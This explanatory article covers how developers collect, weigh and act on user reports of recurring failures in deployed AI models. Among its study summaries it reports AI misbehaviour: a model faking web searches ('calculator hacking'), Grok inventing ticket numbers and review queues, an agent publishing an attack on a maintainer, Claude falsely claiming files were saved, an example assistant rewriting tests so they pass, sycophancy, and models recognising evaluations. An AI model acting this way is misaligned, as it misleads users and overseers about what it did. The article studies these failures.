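# Using user reports of recurring failures to find misbehavior in deployed AI models

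## What a user report can and cannot show

People report bad behavior in AI models by pressing a thumbs-down button, typing a bug command, complaining on a forum, posting a screenshot, or sending a finding to a program that pays for it. Developers read these reports to learn how a model misbehaves after release, when many more people use it, for many more tasks, than in any test. The practice comes from how developers handle bug reports in ordinary software, but language models fail in ways that make each report harder to interpret.

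In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, a coding assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, complained that it had become forgetful. Anthropic's test results looked normal, and its staff could not at first reproduce the problem. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the users were right, and changes to the software around the model had made Claude Code worse. Nobody could have known this from the complaints alone, which at first looked much like the usual variation in feedback.

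### Failures, occurrences and reports

A failure is a kind of unwanted model behavior, such as inventing citations, and each instance of it is an occurrence. A recurring failure is one that appears again across users, conversations or model versions. A user report is any deliberate message from a user that a model did something wrong, from a thumbs-down to a written bug report.

The number of reports can differ greatly from the number of failures. Suppose a model invents citations in 2,000 conversations in one week, 30 of those users press thumbs-down, and five of the 30 also complain on a forum. The developer has 35 reports of the same kind of failure and no reports of the other 1,970 occurrences. Another user might press thumbs-down on a correct answer they didn't like, which adds a report without a failure.

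*Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues, 2009), which describes Microsoft's system for collecting crash reports, makes a similar distinction for software. It calls a single event an "error" and its root cause in the code a "bug". An occurrence corresponds to an error in this sense. A failure falls between an error and a bug, and is what users can describe before anyone knows the cause. One cause may produce several failures, and problems with different causes may look to users like the same failure.

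A single report shows only that someone objected to something in one conversation, at one time, under one configuration of the product. It doesn't give the failure rate (the share of comparable conversations in which the failure occurs), because people whose conversations went well mostly said nothing. It seldom gives a cause either. A report is useful because a person who knew what they wanted has pointed to a conversation worth reading, and sometimes the developer has no other way to get to it. *Anthropic*, a blog post by the programmer Willison about a run of server bugs in 2025, quotes the company's explanation that its privacy controls limit when engineers may read conversations, particularly those that users have not reported.

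### Where in the system a failure can arise

Users say "the model" got something wrong. What answers them is a stack of parts, and any of them can be at fault.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. It starts with a base model that has already learned from a large body of text, then trains it on examples of ideal responses. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to prompts, and reward signals, such as scores for correctness, helpfulness, safety and user approval, determine which responses become more or less likely. Changing the mix of signals can make the model behave worse, as happened in April 2025 when an update made GPT-4o flatter its users. Training also continues after launch. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each of which combined many adjustments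 that the company had tested separately.

The developer then places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's messages. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools and memory. It can cause failures that look exactly like those of a weak model. For example, when a conversation grows too long, OpenAI's coding assistant Codex has the model summarize it and then continues from the summary. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that tests confirmed a drop in performance as these summaries piled up within a session. To the user, this drop also looks like the assistant forgetting.

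Failures can also come from the servers that run a model. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip from different makers, and in August and September 2025 three separate bugs degraded its answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarizes the company's findings: a routing error that affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, a misconfiguration that corrupted output on some servers, and a compiler bug that affected another model for almost two weeks. The symptoms varied by platform, so the reports did not point to a single cause. But Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice posted during the incident, credited detailed community reports with helping the company isolate the bugs.

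These layers also change on different schedules while the model keeps its name. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured rates of misbehavior in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and found that the rates often varied more while one model was in service than between that model and its successor. Changes to the system prompt, among other things, confound the comparison, but the finding is still a good reason to want a date on every report.

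### Why testing before release misses failures

Before a release, OpenAI runs fixed test sets, has experts try the model by hand, checks its safety and gives it to a small group of users. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI concluded that "our evals won't catch everything". An eval, or evaluation, is a repeatable test of a model's behavior on a fixed set of tasks or prompts. Williams and colleagues see three weaknesses in the usual evals. They cover too few uses. Their prompts are often chosen for being difficult or adversarial, so the results are a poor guide to how often a failure occurs in ordinary use. And models can recognize them as tests. When the researchers showed GPT-5.2 transcripts and asked which were evaluations, it identified 98.9% to 100% of the real evaluations and mislabeled 5.38% of ordinary conversations as evaluations, relying largely on obvious cues such as exam-style questions.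 A clean result is less reassuring if the model can recognize the test, though this doesn't prove that the model behaves differently when tested.

A test can easily miss a rare failure. If a failure occurs with probability p in each conversation, the chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. In a sample of 100,000 conversations, a failure must have a true rate of about 0.003%, or three in 100,000, to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once, according to *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026). A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a test of a million, but it would occur around a hundred times in a service that handles a billion.

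Larger and more realistic tests help. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, cut them off at a user's message and had the new model write the next answer. Their forecasts of failure rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates later observed. Their worst error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of that error seems to have come from differences between the test setup and the live service, even though the conversations were real.

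Real conversations also run longer than most tests. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) simulated over 200,000 conversations with 15 models and found that performance fell by 39% on average when instructions came over several turns instead of all at once. Most of the loss was in reliability, with the same model doing well in one run and badly in another. Those models are old now, but newer ones still have the problem to some degree. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on medical questions and found average losses of up to 30% when the possible answers came one after another. Public data can be a poor substitute for these longer conversations. About 67% of the conversations that Sheahan and Carroll drew from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, had two user messages or fewer,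 and forecasts based on them were far worse for failures that involve tools.

Other failures need a particular combination of settings, files or hardware. Gazzola, Mariani and colleagues (2017), in *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures*, examined 119 bug reports from users of five ordinary applications and judged that 70% of the faults were inherently hard to find before release, most often because there were too many combinations to try. In one case, the word processor OpenOffice made bracketed text disappear, but only when the user changed a paragraph in the Verdana font to bold italics, which a sensible tester might never do. With a language model, any sentence can be part of the input, so there are even more combinations to try.

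### How a bad answer differs from a crash

When a Windows program crashes, the computer detects it and, if the user agrees, sends Microsoft a report. According to Glerum and colleagues, the report contains the program's name and version, the module that failed, and the position of the instruction where the program stopped. If programmers need more, the system can collect a "minidump", an abbreviated copy of the program's memory. Two crashes with the same details probably come from the same bug, so software can sort the reports before anyone reads them.

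The journal version of *Debugging in the (Very) Large* compared bugs across Windows, Excel and other Microsoft products and found that those reported automatically were 4.5 to 5.1 times more likely to be fixed than those people reported directly. It attributes the difference to automatic reports recording the program's internal state, whereas people describe symptoms. The two groups of bugs may also differ in other ways (a confusing menu, for example, doesn't cause a crash), so the quality of the reports may not explain the whole gap. But a person's report about a language model also describes symptoms, usually without a crash record to supply the missing detail.

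A model that gives a false answer still completes the request normally, so the server detects no error. Gazzola and colleagues call a failure "silent" if the system does not detect it and a user without special knowledge would not recognize it. Of the 83 hard-to-find failures in their study, 44 were silent. The study drew on users' bug reports, so it included only silent failures that someone knew enough to notice. The true share is presumably higher.

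Fluent prose makes many chat model failures hard for users to notice. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a user who felt a strong earthquake and asked where it had been centered. ChatGPT confidently gave the details of a different earthquake. This user could object because they had felt the ground shake, but someone asking out of curiosity would have had no reason to. Another user asked for a spreadsheet macro and didn't learn that it deleted whole rows until they had run it and lost the data. Calculator hacking is even harder to catch because the answer may well be correct.

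An engineer may also be unable to reproduce a reported failure. Models normally choose each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random, and answers can vary even with that randomness turned off. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes 1,000 identical requests to one model that produced 80 different answers. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed the physicist Richard Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". The answers varied because of server load. A busy server processes requests in larger batches, which changes the order in which it adds numbers, and the resulting rounding differences can change which token the model chooses. One good answer on a second try is therefore weak evidence against the user's report.

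Developers can supply some of the trace that a user report lacks. Tibo recounts that OpenAI rebuilt the feedback command in Codex so that engineers could follow a reported conversation down to the hardware that processed it. A person or another model still has to read the answer to judge whether it was bad.

### The steps from report to fix

The work has nine steps, and each needs something specific from the one before.

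1. Collect. The developer gathers reports from every channel. Each should reach the next step with its conversation, if the user consents, and with the date, channel, model version and settings.
2. Correct for bias. Reported conversations differ systematically from unreported ones, and the resulting error is selection bias. Analysts must say which groups and problems the reports overstate or understate, so that the next step knows where to look.
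3. Check coverage. Analysts search unreported conversations for failures that the reports lack. One guide is implicit feedback, meaning signs of trouble in what a user says or does next. They pass on a fuller list of suspected failures, with examples.
4. Reproduce. Engineers make each suspected failure happen again under known conditions and deliver a measured failure rate, along with the conditions themselves.
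5. Group. Many reports are duplicates, describing a failure that another report already covers. This step turns them into clusters, one per failure, each with a description clear enough to settle whether a new report belongs.
6. Rank. In triage, staff decide how serious each failure is, who should handle it and how soon. Every cluster leaves with a priority and an owner.
7. Trace. The owner finds the layer and, if possible, the exact change responsible. A suspect becomes a cause when removing it makes the failure rate drop.
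8. Fix. The team changes the training, system prompt, harness or servers, and records what it changed.
9. Retest. Engineers measure the failure rate again under the conditions from step 4 and look for regressions, behavior that became worse after the update. They keep the test for the next model, because old failures return.

Few teams can follow this order strictly. The Codex team was soon triaging more than 100 issues a day, according to Tibo, and at that volume it makes sense to group reports roughly first, then reproduce a few from each group. Missing information is harder to work around. If a report lacks the conversation, date or model version, the engineer tracing it must search the training, the system prompt, the harness and the servers, and cannot tell which versions of them the user had.

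## Collecting reports: buttons, bug commands, forums and public posts

The best time to save evidence of a failure is when the user reports it, because a few weeks later the user may have deleted the conversation and the developer may have changed the system prompt. How the report comes in largely determines what evidence is saved. A thumbs-down in ChatGPT or Claude includes the conversation, but often no explanation of what was wrong. A post on X may explain the problem very well and include only a cropped screenshot.

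### The main channels

Developers publish few figures on how many reports each channel brings in, so the volumes below are rough.

| Channel | Volume | Who uses it | What the developer receives | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down | Highest | Anyone using the product | The conversation, sometimes a comment | No explanation |
| Feedback or bug command | Moderate | Mostly programmers | A description, the conversation, often code | Disabled for many business customers |
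| Support ticket | Moderate | Mostly paying customers | A description and a way to reply | Often no conversation |
| Public issue tracker | Over 100 a day for a popular tool | Programmers | Steps, versions, comments from other users | Repetition, and private details left out |
| Developer forum | Low to moderate | Programmers and enthusiasts | Discussion and comparisons | Staff may never read it |
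| Social media | Very high, mostly irrelevant | Anyone with an account | A screenshot or a link | Hard to verify or trace |
| Staff report | Low | Employees | Internal records and quick answers | Staff are unusual users |

Users leave many thumbs-downs because each takes only one click. When a user clicks either thumb in Claude, Anthropic stores the entire conversation and the user's custom styles and preferences, according to its page *Is my data used for model training?*. For business customers, it also stores the model settings. OpenAI says feedback in ChatGPT also covers the entire conversation. Even with the whole conversation, an engineer may not be able to tell what the user objected to. If the model misreads a spreadsheet in its second answer and the user notices only at the twentieth, the thumbs-down is attached to the twentieth answer, which may follow logically from the earlier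 mistake.

Fewer people use a bug command, but each report contains more information. In Claude Code, typing /feedback sends Anthropic a copy of the full conversation, including code, and can also open an issue in the product's public bug tracker on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Anthropic's *Data usage* also lists places where the command is off by default, including the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, through which many companies use Claude. A failure that mainly affects those companies may therefore show up first in a support ticket.

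Each support ticket comes from a known person, so staff can ask for details. But a support agent's job is to resolve the customer's problem. If a workaround or a refund does that, the agent may close the ticket without telling anyone who works on the model.

On a public tracker or forum, users can see each other's reports and compare versions and settings. They sometimes establish that a failure is recurring before any engineer has looked at it. They can also settle on a wrong explanation and repeat it for weeks. Because the pages are public, people leave out the confidential document or code that triggered the failure.

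Employees can look up internal records and try a fix the same day. But they may be running a newer version than the public has, and they know how to word a request so that it works.

Some users complain to the model itself. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes a case in which Grok, xAI's chatbot, spent months inventing ticket numbers, review queues and 48-to-72-hour waiting times for a user's suggested edits to Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia. Grok had no access to any such system. A user in this position thinks they have reported the problem, but the developer never hears of it. Unless a chatbot has a working way to file reports, it should tell people where to find the actual report button.

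### What a useful report contains

There is decent evidence on what information in a bug report helps programmers fix the bug. In *What Makes a Good Bug Report?*, Bettenburg, Just and colleagues surveyed developers and experienced bug reporters from the open-source projects Apache, Eclipse and Mozilla, and received 466 responses. The developers marked which types of information they had used to fix bugs, then picked the three that had helped most. Of those who had used steps to reproduce the bug, 83% put them in their top three. The figure was 57% for stack traces, which show what the program was executing when it failed, and 51% for test cases.

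The reporters already knew what developers needed. Their ranking had a correlation of 0.84 with the developers' own, where 1 would be a perfect match. But there was almost no correlation between what developers found most helpful and what reporters supplied, because the useful items were hard to produce. Of the reporters who had supplied test cases, 75% named them among the three hardest things to provide, and 51% of those who had supplied steps to reproduce the bug said the same about the steps. Only 2% had trouble describing what the software did, and 3% had trouble describing what they had expected it to do. These reporters had each filed at least 25 reports, so ordinary users presumably do worse.

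Both wrong and missing information in bug reports delay developers. Among surveyed developers who had run into each problem, 79% ranked errors in the steps to reproduce among the three problems that delayed them most, and 74% ranked incomplete reports there, though one developer told the researchers that "the biggest causes of delay are not wrong information, but absent information." Reporters can get even basic facts wrong. They filed 205 Eclipse bugs under Windows that someone later reassigned to Linux.

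It makes sense, then, for the product to collect the information users find difficult to provide and to ask them only for what they alone know. This is easier with a chatbot than with a word processor, because the conversation largely serves as the steps to reproduce and the developer's software already has it. But the software has no record of what the user intended. If someone gives a thumbs-down to an accurate summary of a contract because it left out the termination clause they needed, the conversation may not show why.

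Reports about language models also need to give the exact version, the time of the failure and the number of attempts. These details mattered less for older software. Only 12% of the developers who had used version numbers put them in their top three items, but the programs they were fixing stayed the same until someone installed an update, while a hosted model can change without one. None of the 16 items in the survey covered how often a bug occurred, but a language model may fail on one try in 20 with the same prompt.

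*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) calls for standardized "AI flaw reports" from outside researchers, along with paid programs and legal protection for the people who file them. According to Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, the form has fields for the system, timestamps, a description of the flaw, how to reproduce it, which policies it violates, and tags that help staff set priorities. Software fills in some fields, and others are optional. For flaws in a model's output, they recommend adding a measure of how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts. The proposal also includes a coordination center that would pass reports to every affected company, since a flaw in one model is often present in others.

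The form suits researchers better than the public. Most users have never read a developer's policies, and plenty of failures don't violate any. Forgetting an instruction, for example, breaks no rule. For an ordinary user report, the following is enough:

- the full conversation, with any files and tool results the model used
- the product, model and version
- settings such as memory, custom instructions and connected tools
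- the date and time, with the time zone
- what the user expected, what the model did, and the message where it went wrong
- how many times the user tried, and how many of those tries failed

Consider an invented complaint about a coding assistant:

> It's ignoring my instructions AGAIN. Was fine last week!!

An engineer can do almost nothing with this. The same user could have written:

> Problem: The assistant edits my test files after I tell it not to. It seems to happen once the app has summarized a long session.
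>
> Product: Desktop app 4.2, standard model. Memory on, no custom instructions, one code repository connected.
>
> Time: November 3, 14:10 UTC. I first noticed it on November 1.
>
> Expected: It leaves the tests folder alone, as I asked in my first message.
>
> Actual: At message 41, right after the summary, it rewrote two tests so they would pass.
>
> Attempts: I tried the same task in ten new sessions. It edited the tests in three of the five long sessions and in none of the five short ones.
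>
> Conversation: Attached. I replaced the customer names.

The engineer can now open the conversation at message 41, check whether the summary dropped the instruction, and look up what changed around November 1. Ten sessions are far too few to estimate a failure rate, but they give the engineer reason to check the harness first.

Few people will spend an hour reporting a failure for a company's benefit. The app could fill in the product, settings and time automatically, then ask what the user expected and whether the problem had happened before. Bettenburg and colleagues built an early version of such a helper, CueZilla, which rated bug reports and suggested what to add, such as a screenshot. Its ratings matched developers' exactly for only 31% to 48% of reports, though they were usually within one point on a five-point scale. A current language model could probably do much better, and could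 ask for missing details while the user still remembers them.

### Consent, redaction and retention

The conversation is the most useful part of a report and also the most sensitive. People share medical results, unreleased code and family quarrels with chatbots. Some of this concerns other people who haven't agreed to share it, such as a colleague whose email the user pasted in.

Sending a report can also override a user's earlier privacy choice. If a user on a consumer plan has declined to let Anthropic train on their data, Anthropic normally keeps their Claude Code sessions for 30 days. If that user sends a session with /feedback, Anthropic keeps the transcript for five years. Similarly, when a user clicks a thumbs button in Claude, Anthropic may keep the conversation for up to five years and train models on it. People who have opted out of training in ChatGPT can still send feedback,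 and OpenAI states on the feedback form that it may use the chat to train its models.

These rules are easy to misunderstand. On OpenAI's forum, o.auth worried in *Thumbs up/down appear = Conversation used for training?* that the presence of the buttons meant OpenAI was training on their chats. Another user replied that the buttons stay visible when training is off. A user who is unsure about this may never press the buttons, and the developer then loses their reports.

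Claude Code has a clearer arrangement for its satisfaction survey, which asks "How is Claude doing this session?" Answering it sends only a rating. A second question may then ask whether Anthropic can look at the session, and nothing more leaves the user's computer unless they choose yes. Anthropic keeps these transcripts for up to six months and can't use them to train models. Asking separately surely means the company gets fewer transcripts, but the people who agree know what they are agreeing to. The ratings are useful even without transcripts, because a drop after an update is a reason to investigate, though it doesn't show what went wrong.

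At work, the person pressing the button may not have the right to share the conversation. OpenAI's Playground, a page where programmers try out its models, shows the thumbs-down button only if their organization has enabled it. Clicking the button brings up an option to share the conversation so far, including any uploaded files. Claude Code never prompts users to share transcripts in organizations whose contracts bar Anthropic from keeping their data.

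Redaction offers limited protection. Before a survey transcript leaves the user's computer, Claude Code removes known patterns of API keys and tokens, the passwords that programs use to identify themselves, but sends everything else unchanged, including source code and file contents. Software can find keys by their regular form, which a diagnosis or a client's name lacks.

Redaction can also remove the failure. If a model confused two patients called Marta Lind and Maria Lind, replacing both names with "[NAME]" would hide the confusion from an engineer. Giving each patient a different invented name is better, if the new names are as easy to confuse as the old ones. The engineer should then check that the failure still occurs with the edited text.

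Other protections similarly limit what engineers can learn from a report. Anthropic separates feedback from the user's identity before using it, so engineers presumably can't ask the user a follow-up question. It also leaves out raw content from connected services such as Google Drive. If Claude misread a document there, the report will contain the wrong answer but not the document, unless the user had copied the text into the chat.

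Anthropic now keeps feedback and bug reports for five years, down from ten in 2024. Keeping some of them is useful because engineers can rerun an old conversation on a new model to see whether a failure has come back. But they rarely need the original conversation for this, and can delete it once they have written a test that triggers the same failure without the personal details.

### Gathering complaints from public posts

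Researchers outside the companies can't see what users send through the feedback buttons, so they work from what people post in public. Public posts also let them compare products from different developers, which no company can do with only its own reports.

For *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025), Li, Ma and colleagues searched 51 Reddit forums for discussion of seven chatbots between November 2022 and June 2025. They began with 28,058 posts and 348,231 comments. They kept only posts that named one of the chatbots and removed repeated text and comments of ten words or fewer, which left 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments. The language model GPT-4.1-mini picked out the complaints and sorted them into seven categories from the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. To check the model, the researchers coded 200 entries by hand, and it chose the same category 87% of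 the time.

On average, 61% of the complaints about a chatbot concerned reliability, which covers false or inconsistent answers and poor performance. Another 16% concerned accountability and transparency, and 10% concerned security and resilience. The researchers then tested whether each chatbot drew more complaints of a given kind than expected if all seven had the same mix.

| Chatbot | More than expected | Fewer than expected |
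|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Safety, fairness, explainability | Security and resilience, reliability |
| Claude | Security and resilience | Privacy, fairness |
| Gemini | Privacy, reliability | Safety, security and resilience |
| DeepSeek | Security and resilience, privacy, accountability, fairness | Reliability, safety |
| Llama | Reliability, security and resilience | Safety, fairness, privacy, explainability |
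| Qwen | Reliability | All the others |
| Mistral | None | Safety, explainability |

The category names can mislead. Claude's excess in "security and resilience" came largely from outages and interruptions, which have little to do with the model's behavior. One of Gemini's privacy complaints was an objection to a product decision, since the user said that turning off training meant losing their chat history.

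The table also shows only the mix of complaints about each chatbot. Qwen's users complained almost entirely about reliability, but Qwen may still be more reliable than a chatbot whose users complained about many other things as well. Some of the complaints also weren't about failures. One student was demoralized because classmates who made no effort got the same grade, which can happen when a chatbot works as intended.

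For a developer, the individual posts are probably more useful than the percentages. One programmer reported that ChatGPT had suggested turning off a browser security protection across a whole website to get past a bug, and hadn't mentioned the danger. That report is specific enough for a developer to test on the current model the same day. Finding such posts takes work, because the model that labeled the complaints wrote 25,938 different descriptions of specific problems for 32,302 complaints, and hardly any two matched word for word.

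Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, looked for something much narrower, namely real cases of scheming. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that the developer or user did not intend. They also counted behavior that was only covert or only contrary to what people wanted, and called it "scheming-related". Their material came from X between October 12, 2025 and March 12, 2026.

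The researchers first collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI, contained words suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything doubtful, removed 94.6% of these as clearly irrelevant. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the remaining 183,420 posts and their screenshots and scored each out of nine, with instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt. A score of five required clear evidence, and a scheming-related explanation had to be more likely than a mundane one. Only 895 posts scored five or higher. After merging posts about the same event and removing experiments, the researchers had 698 incidents.

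Most of these were fairly minor, with 516 incidents scoring five, 152 scoring six, 29 scoring seven and only one scoring eight. In the incident that scored eight, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected a software agent's code change, and the agent then published a blog post attacking the maintainer. In a more typical case, Claude Opus 4.6 twice assured a user that it had saved files to disk when it hadn't, and the user lost the data when the session was summarized. An engineer could treat that as an ordinary recurring failure without deciding whether it is related to scheming.

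The reliability of the count depends mainly on the scoring model. On 52 test posts, the model agreed with the consensus of two human experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). But 52 posts are too few to reveal a small error rate. Even if the model wrongly passed only one irrelevant post in a thousand, it would add about 180 false reports to a total of 895.

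Some posts may also be fake. A link to a shared chat is hard to forge because the developer's site displays the conversation, but anyone can edit a screenshot. The researchers told the model to mark down jokes, promotions and implausible claims, and they acknowledge that some fakes may remain. They also removed usernames before anyone looked at the posts. This protects the people who wrote them, but a developer who wants to investigate has to find the original post and ask its author for the conversation.

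The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Posts that passed the first filter rose by a factor of only 1.7, and negative posts about AI in general by 1.3, so an increase in posting doesn't explain the whole rise. Models may have started misbehaving more often, or more people may have started using agents that can delete files and send emails. Users may also have become better at documenting what went wrong. Public posts aren't enough to tell which of these explanations are right, because nobody knows how many sessions produced no complaint.

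The centre has kept counting, and its Loss of Control Observatory logged more than 300 cases in July 2026, almost double the number for June, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). The earlier study had already found 319 in the month to March 12, so either the number fell by about half in the spring and then recovered, or the method changed.

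## Allowing for who reports and what they notice

A failure leads to a user report only if someone notices it and then takes the trouble to report it. For any one failure:

expected reports = conversations × failure rate × chance that the user notices × chance that a user who notices reports it

Suppose an assistant that handles 1,000,000 conversations a week sometimes gets stuck printing the same bullet point and sometimes gives the wrong dose of a medicine.

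| | Formatting loop | Wrong dose |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 1% | 0.5% |
| Occurrences | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Chance that the user notices | 90% | 5% |
| Noticed occurrences | 9,000 | 250 |
| Chance that a user who notices reports it | 2% | 2% |
| Expected reports | 180 | 5 |

The loop is twice as common as the wrong dose, but it produces 36 times as many reports. A team that ranked failures by number of reports would put the wrong dose near the bottom. In a product with only 100,000 conversations, the expected number of dose reports would be 0.5, and the team would have about a 61% chance of getting none.

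The developer can estimate the number of occurrences by dividing the five reports by 5% and 2%, which gives 5,000, but this estimate is very imprecise. Small counts vary by chance, so five reports would be compatible with anything from about 1,600 to 11,700 occurrences even if both percentages were exactly right. The percentages are also usually guesses. If only 1% of users notice a wrong dose, rather than 5%, the estimate rises to 25,000.

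The formula is more useful as a list of what may have changed. If reports of a failure double after an update, the failure rate may have doubled, or people may have become twice as likely to notice the failure or to report it.

### What people notice

People mostly catch errors on subjects they already know. In the interviews for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), most participants thought they could generally tell when ChatGPT was wrong, especially on familiar subjects. One judged by whether the wording seemed odd, which is a poor test for a model that writes fluently.

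*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) compares users' choices with the facts. A check of 50 cases found 12 answers that made factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book by a real author. Two users chose the answer with the most mistakes, while another, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until they caught it making something up. Twelve answers are far too few to give an error rate, but they show why users can be so unlikely to notice errors, since people often ask a chatbot about things they don't know much about.

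Many users don't check a chatbot's answers at all. For *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people about what they do when a chatbot gets something wrong. One described reviewing its work as "more of a gut check", and another copied and pasted answers without thinking when short of time.

Even people who notice that an answer is bad may think it is their own fault. "I know what I want semantically, but I can't phrase it," one participant said. Someone who thinks they worded a request badly will reword it rather than report a failure. Others doubted that feedback would help, because the model had apologized and then repeated the same answer. Instead of reporting the problem, they started a new chat, tried another product or finished the work themselves.

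### Who reports

Reporting is rare even among professionals. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers using the company's internal coding assistant. The developers clicked a thumbs button on about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and in about 2% of conversations. These figures include thumbs-ups and don't show how many unrated answers were bad, so they don't estimate the last factor in the formula. But they suggest that the 2% in the example isn't unreasonably low.

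Experienced users are probably overrepresented in user reports. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues' sample included five people with little experience using chatbots for complex tasks, among them schoolteachers and retired people. They tended to give up when a conversation went wrong, and one said of giving feedback, "I didn't know it was possible." The experienced participants, who came from technology companies and universities, complained mostly that the model lost track of long tasks. The inexperienced participants used chatbots for things like medical help and clothing recommendations. If the same pattern holds more widely, people who ask chatbots about medical doses are also the least likely to report an incorrect dose.

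Dissatisfied users also tend to speak up more than satisfied ones. In Google's logs, user messages had negative wording in about 7% of turns and positive wording in only about 1%. Nam and colleagues suggest that users often have to object to get a better answer but gain nothing by giving praise.

This does not necessarily hold for every channel, because high ratings can conceal complaints. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), users gave many perfect fives when an AI interviewer asked for a score, but were much more critical when it asked about their experience.

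The mix of people who report can also change over time. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that might leave users of Claude with false beliefs or lead them to hand over personal decisions to it. Such conversations made up a larger share of those that users rated in late 2025 than in late 2024. The researchers couldn't tell whether the rise came from changes in the model, in its users or in which kinds of users gave ratings. As models make fewer basic mistakes, other problems also make up a larger share of reports, even if they are no more common than before.

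### Publicity, campaigns and expectations

When a post about a failure spreads, other users start looking for the same failure and learn what to call it. They become more likely to notice and report it, so the number of reports can jump while the failure rate stays the same.

Reports can follow the news closely. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, part of a user campaign to keep OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, restored it after protests and retired it on February 13, 2026. Posting surged after the first removal and again after the retirement announcement, and was highest around the retirement. These surges don't clearly show that users were imitating each other, because they were reacting to something that had happened to them. To tell whether a rise in reports comes from publicity or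 from more failures, a developer can measure the failure rate in conversations from before and after the publicity. If the rate hasn't changed, the extra reports came from extra attention.

The campaign also shows how a small group can produce a large count. Wu found 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts, an average of 9.86 each. About 11% of the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about the campaign itself, such as sharing a petition or trying to attract attention. According to eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT*, OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. In its retirement notice, OpenAI (2026) said it had brought the model back after feedback from "a subset of Plus and Pro users".

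Counting accounts instead of posts makes sense, but discarding the posts would be a mistake. In a service with hundreds of millions of users, 0.1% can be hundreds of thousands of people. Some of the posts also contained information about the product's behavior. About 8% of those Wu could classify concerned changes such as safety measures or switching users to another model. OpenAI did switch models, and the head of ChatGPT confirmed in September 2025 that this could happen in the middle of a sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had selected.

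People's expectations affect what they notice. Some participants in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* began by assuming that ChatGPT was highly accurate and became cautious after they caught errors. Such a user may find more errors in the second month than in the first, even though the model hasn't changed, and conclude that it has got worse. Some complaints of decline are entirely correct, as Claude Code's users showed in 2026. In other cases, users are right that something changed but wrong about what.

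Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested the #keep4o complaint that newer models had lost their empathy. They ran 14 scripted emotional conversations five times each on GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and had an AI judge score all 2,100 responses out of ten. Average empathy scores were almost the same for the three models, at 8.73, 8.80 and 8.83. But the score for recognizing a crisis rose from 8.41 for GPT-4o to 9.20 for GPT-5-mini, and the score for avoiding unsafe advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28. In one conversation with a minor about self-harm, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for crisis recognition in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8.

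Users may have experienced this shift as coldness, as the researchers argue, but the study doesn't show that they did. GPT-5-mini is a small model and may differ from the one people were complaining about. The researchers also ran the models outside ChatGPT, with their own system prompt, and judged the answers with their own product, whose definition of empathy may not cover the warmth or style that people missed. A developer who gets this complaint should ask the user for two answers that show the difference, and test for more than the quality the user names.

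### When users like the failure

Some failures please people, such as sycophancy, in which a model flatters or agrees with its users too readily. In two experiments described in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's answers about 9% higher in quality than a non-sycophantic model's.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used system prompts to give GPT-5.4-mini several personalities. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed for wrong answers to factual questions, the version told to put accuracy first was 81.9% accurate, the default version 59.6%, and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. About 400 people then used one version each, either to discuss political questions or to get comments on their emails. They rated the most accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others.

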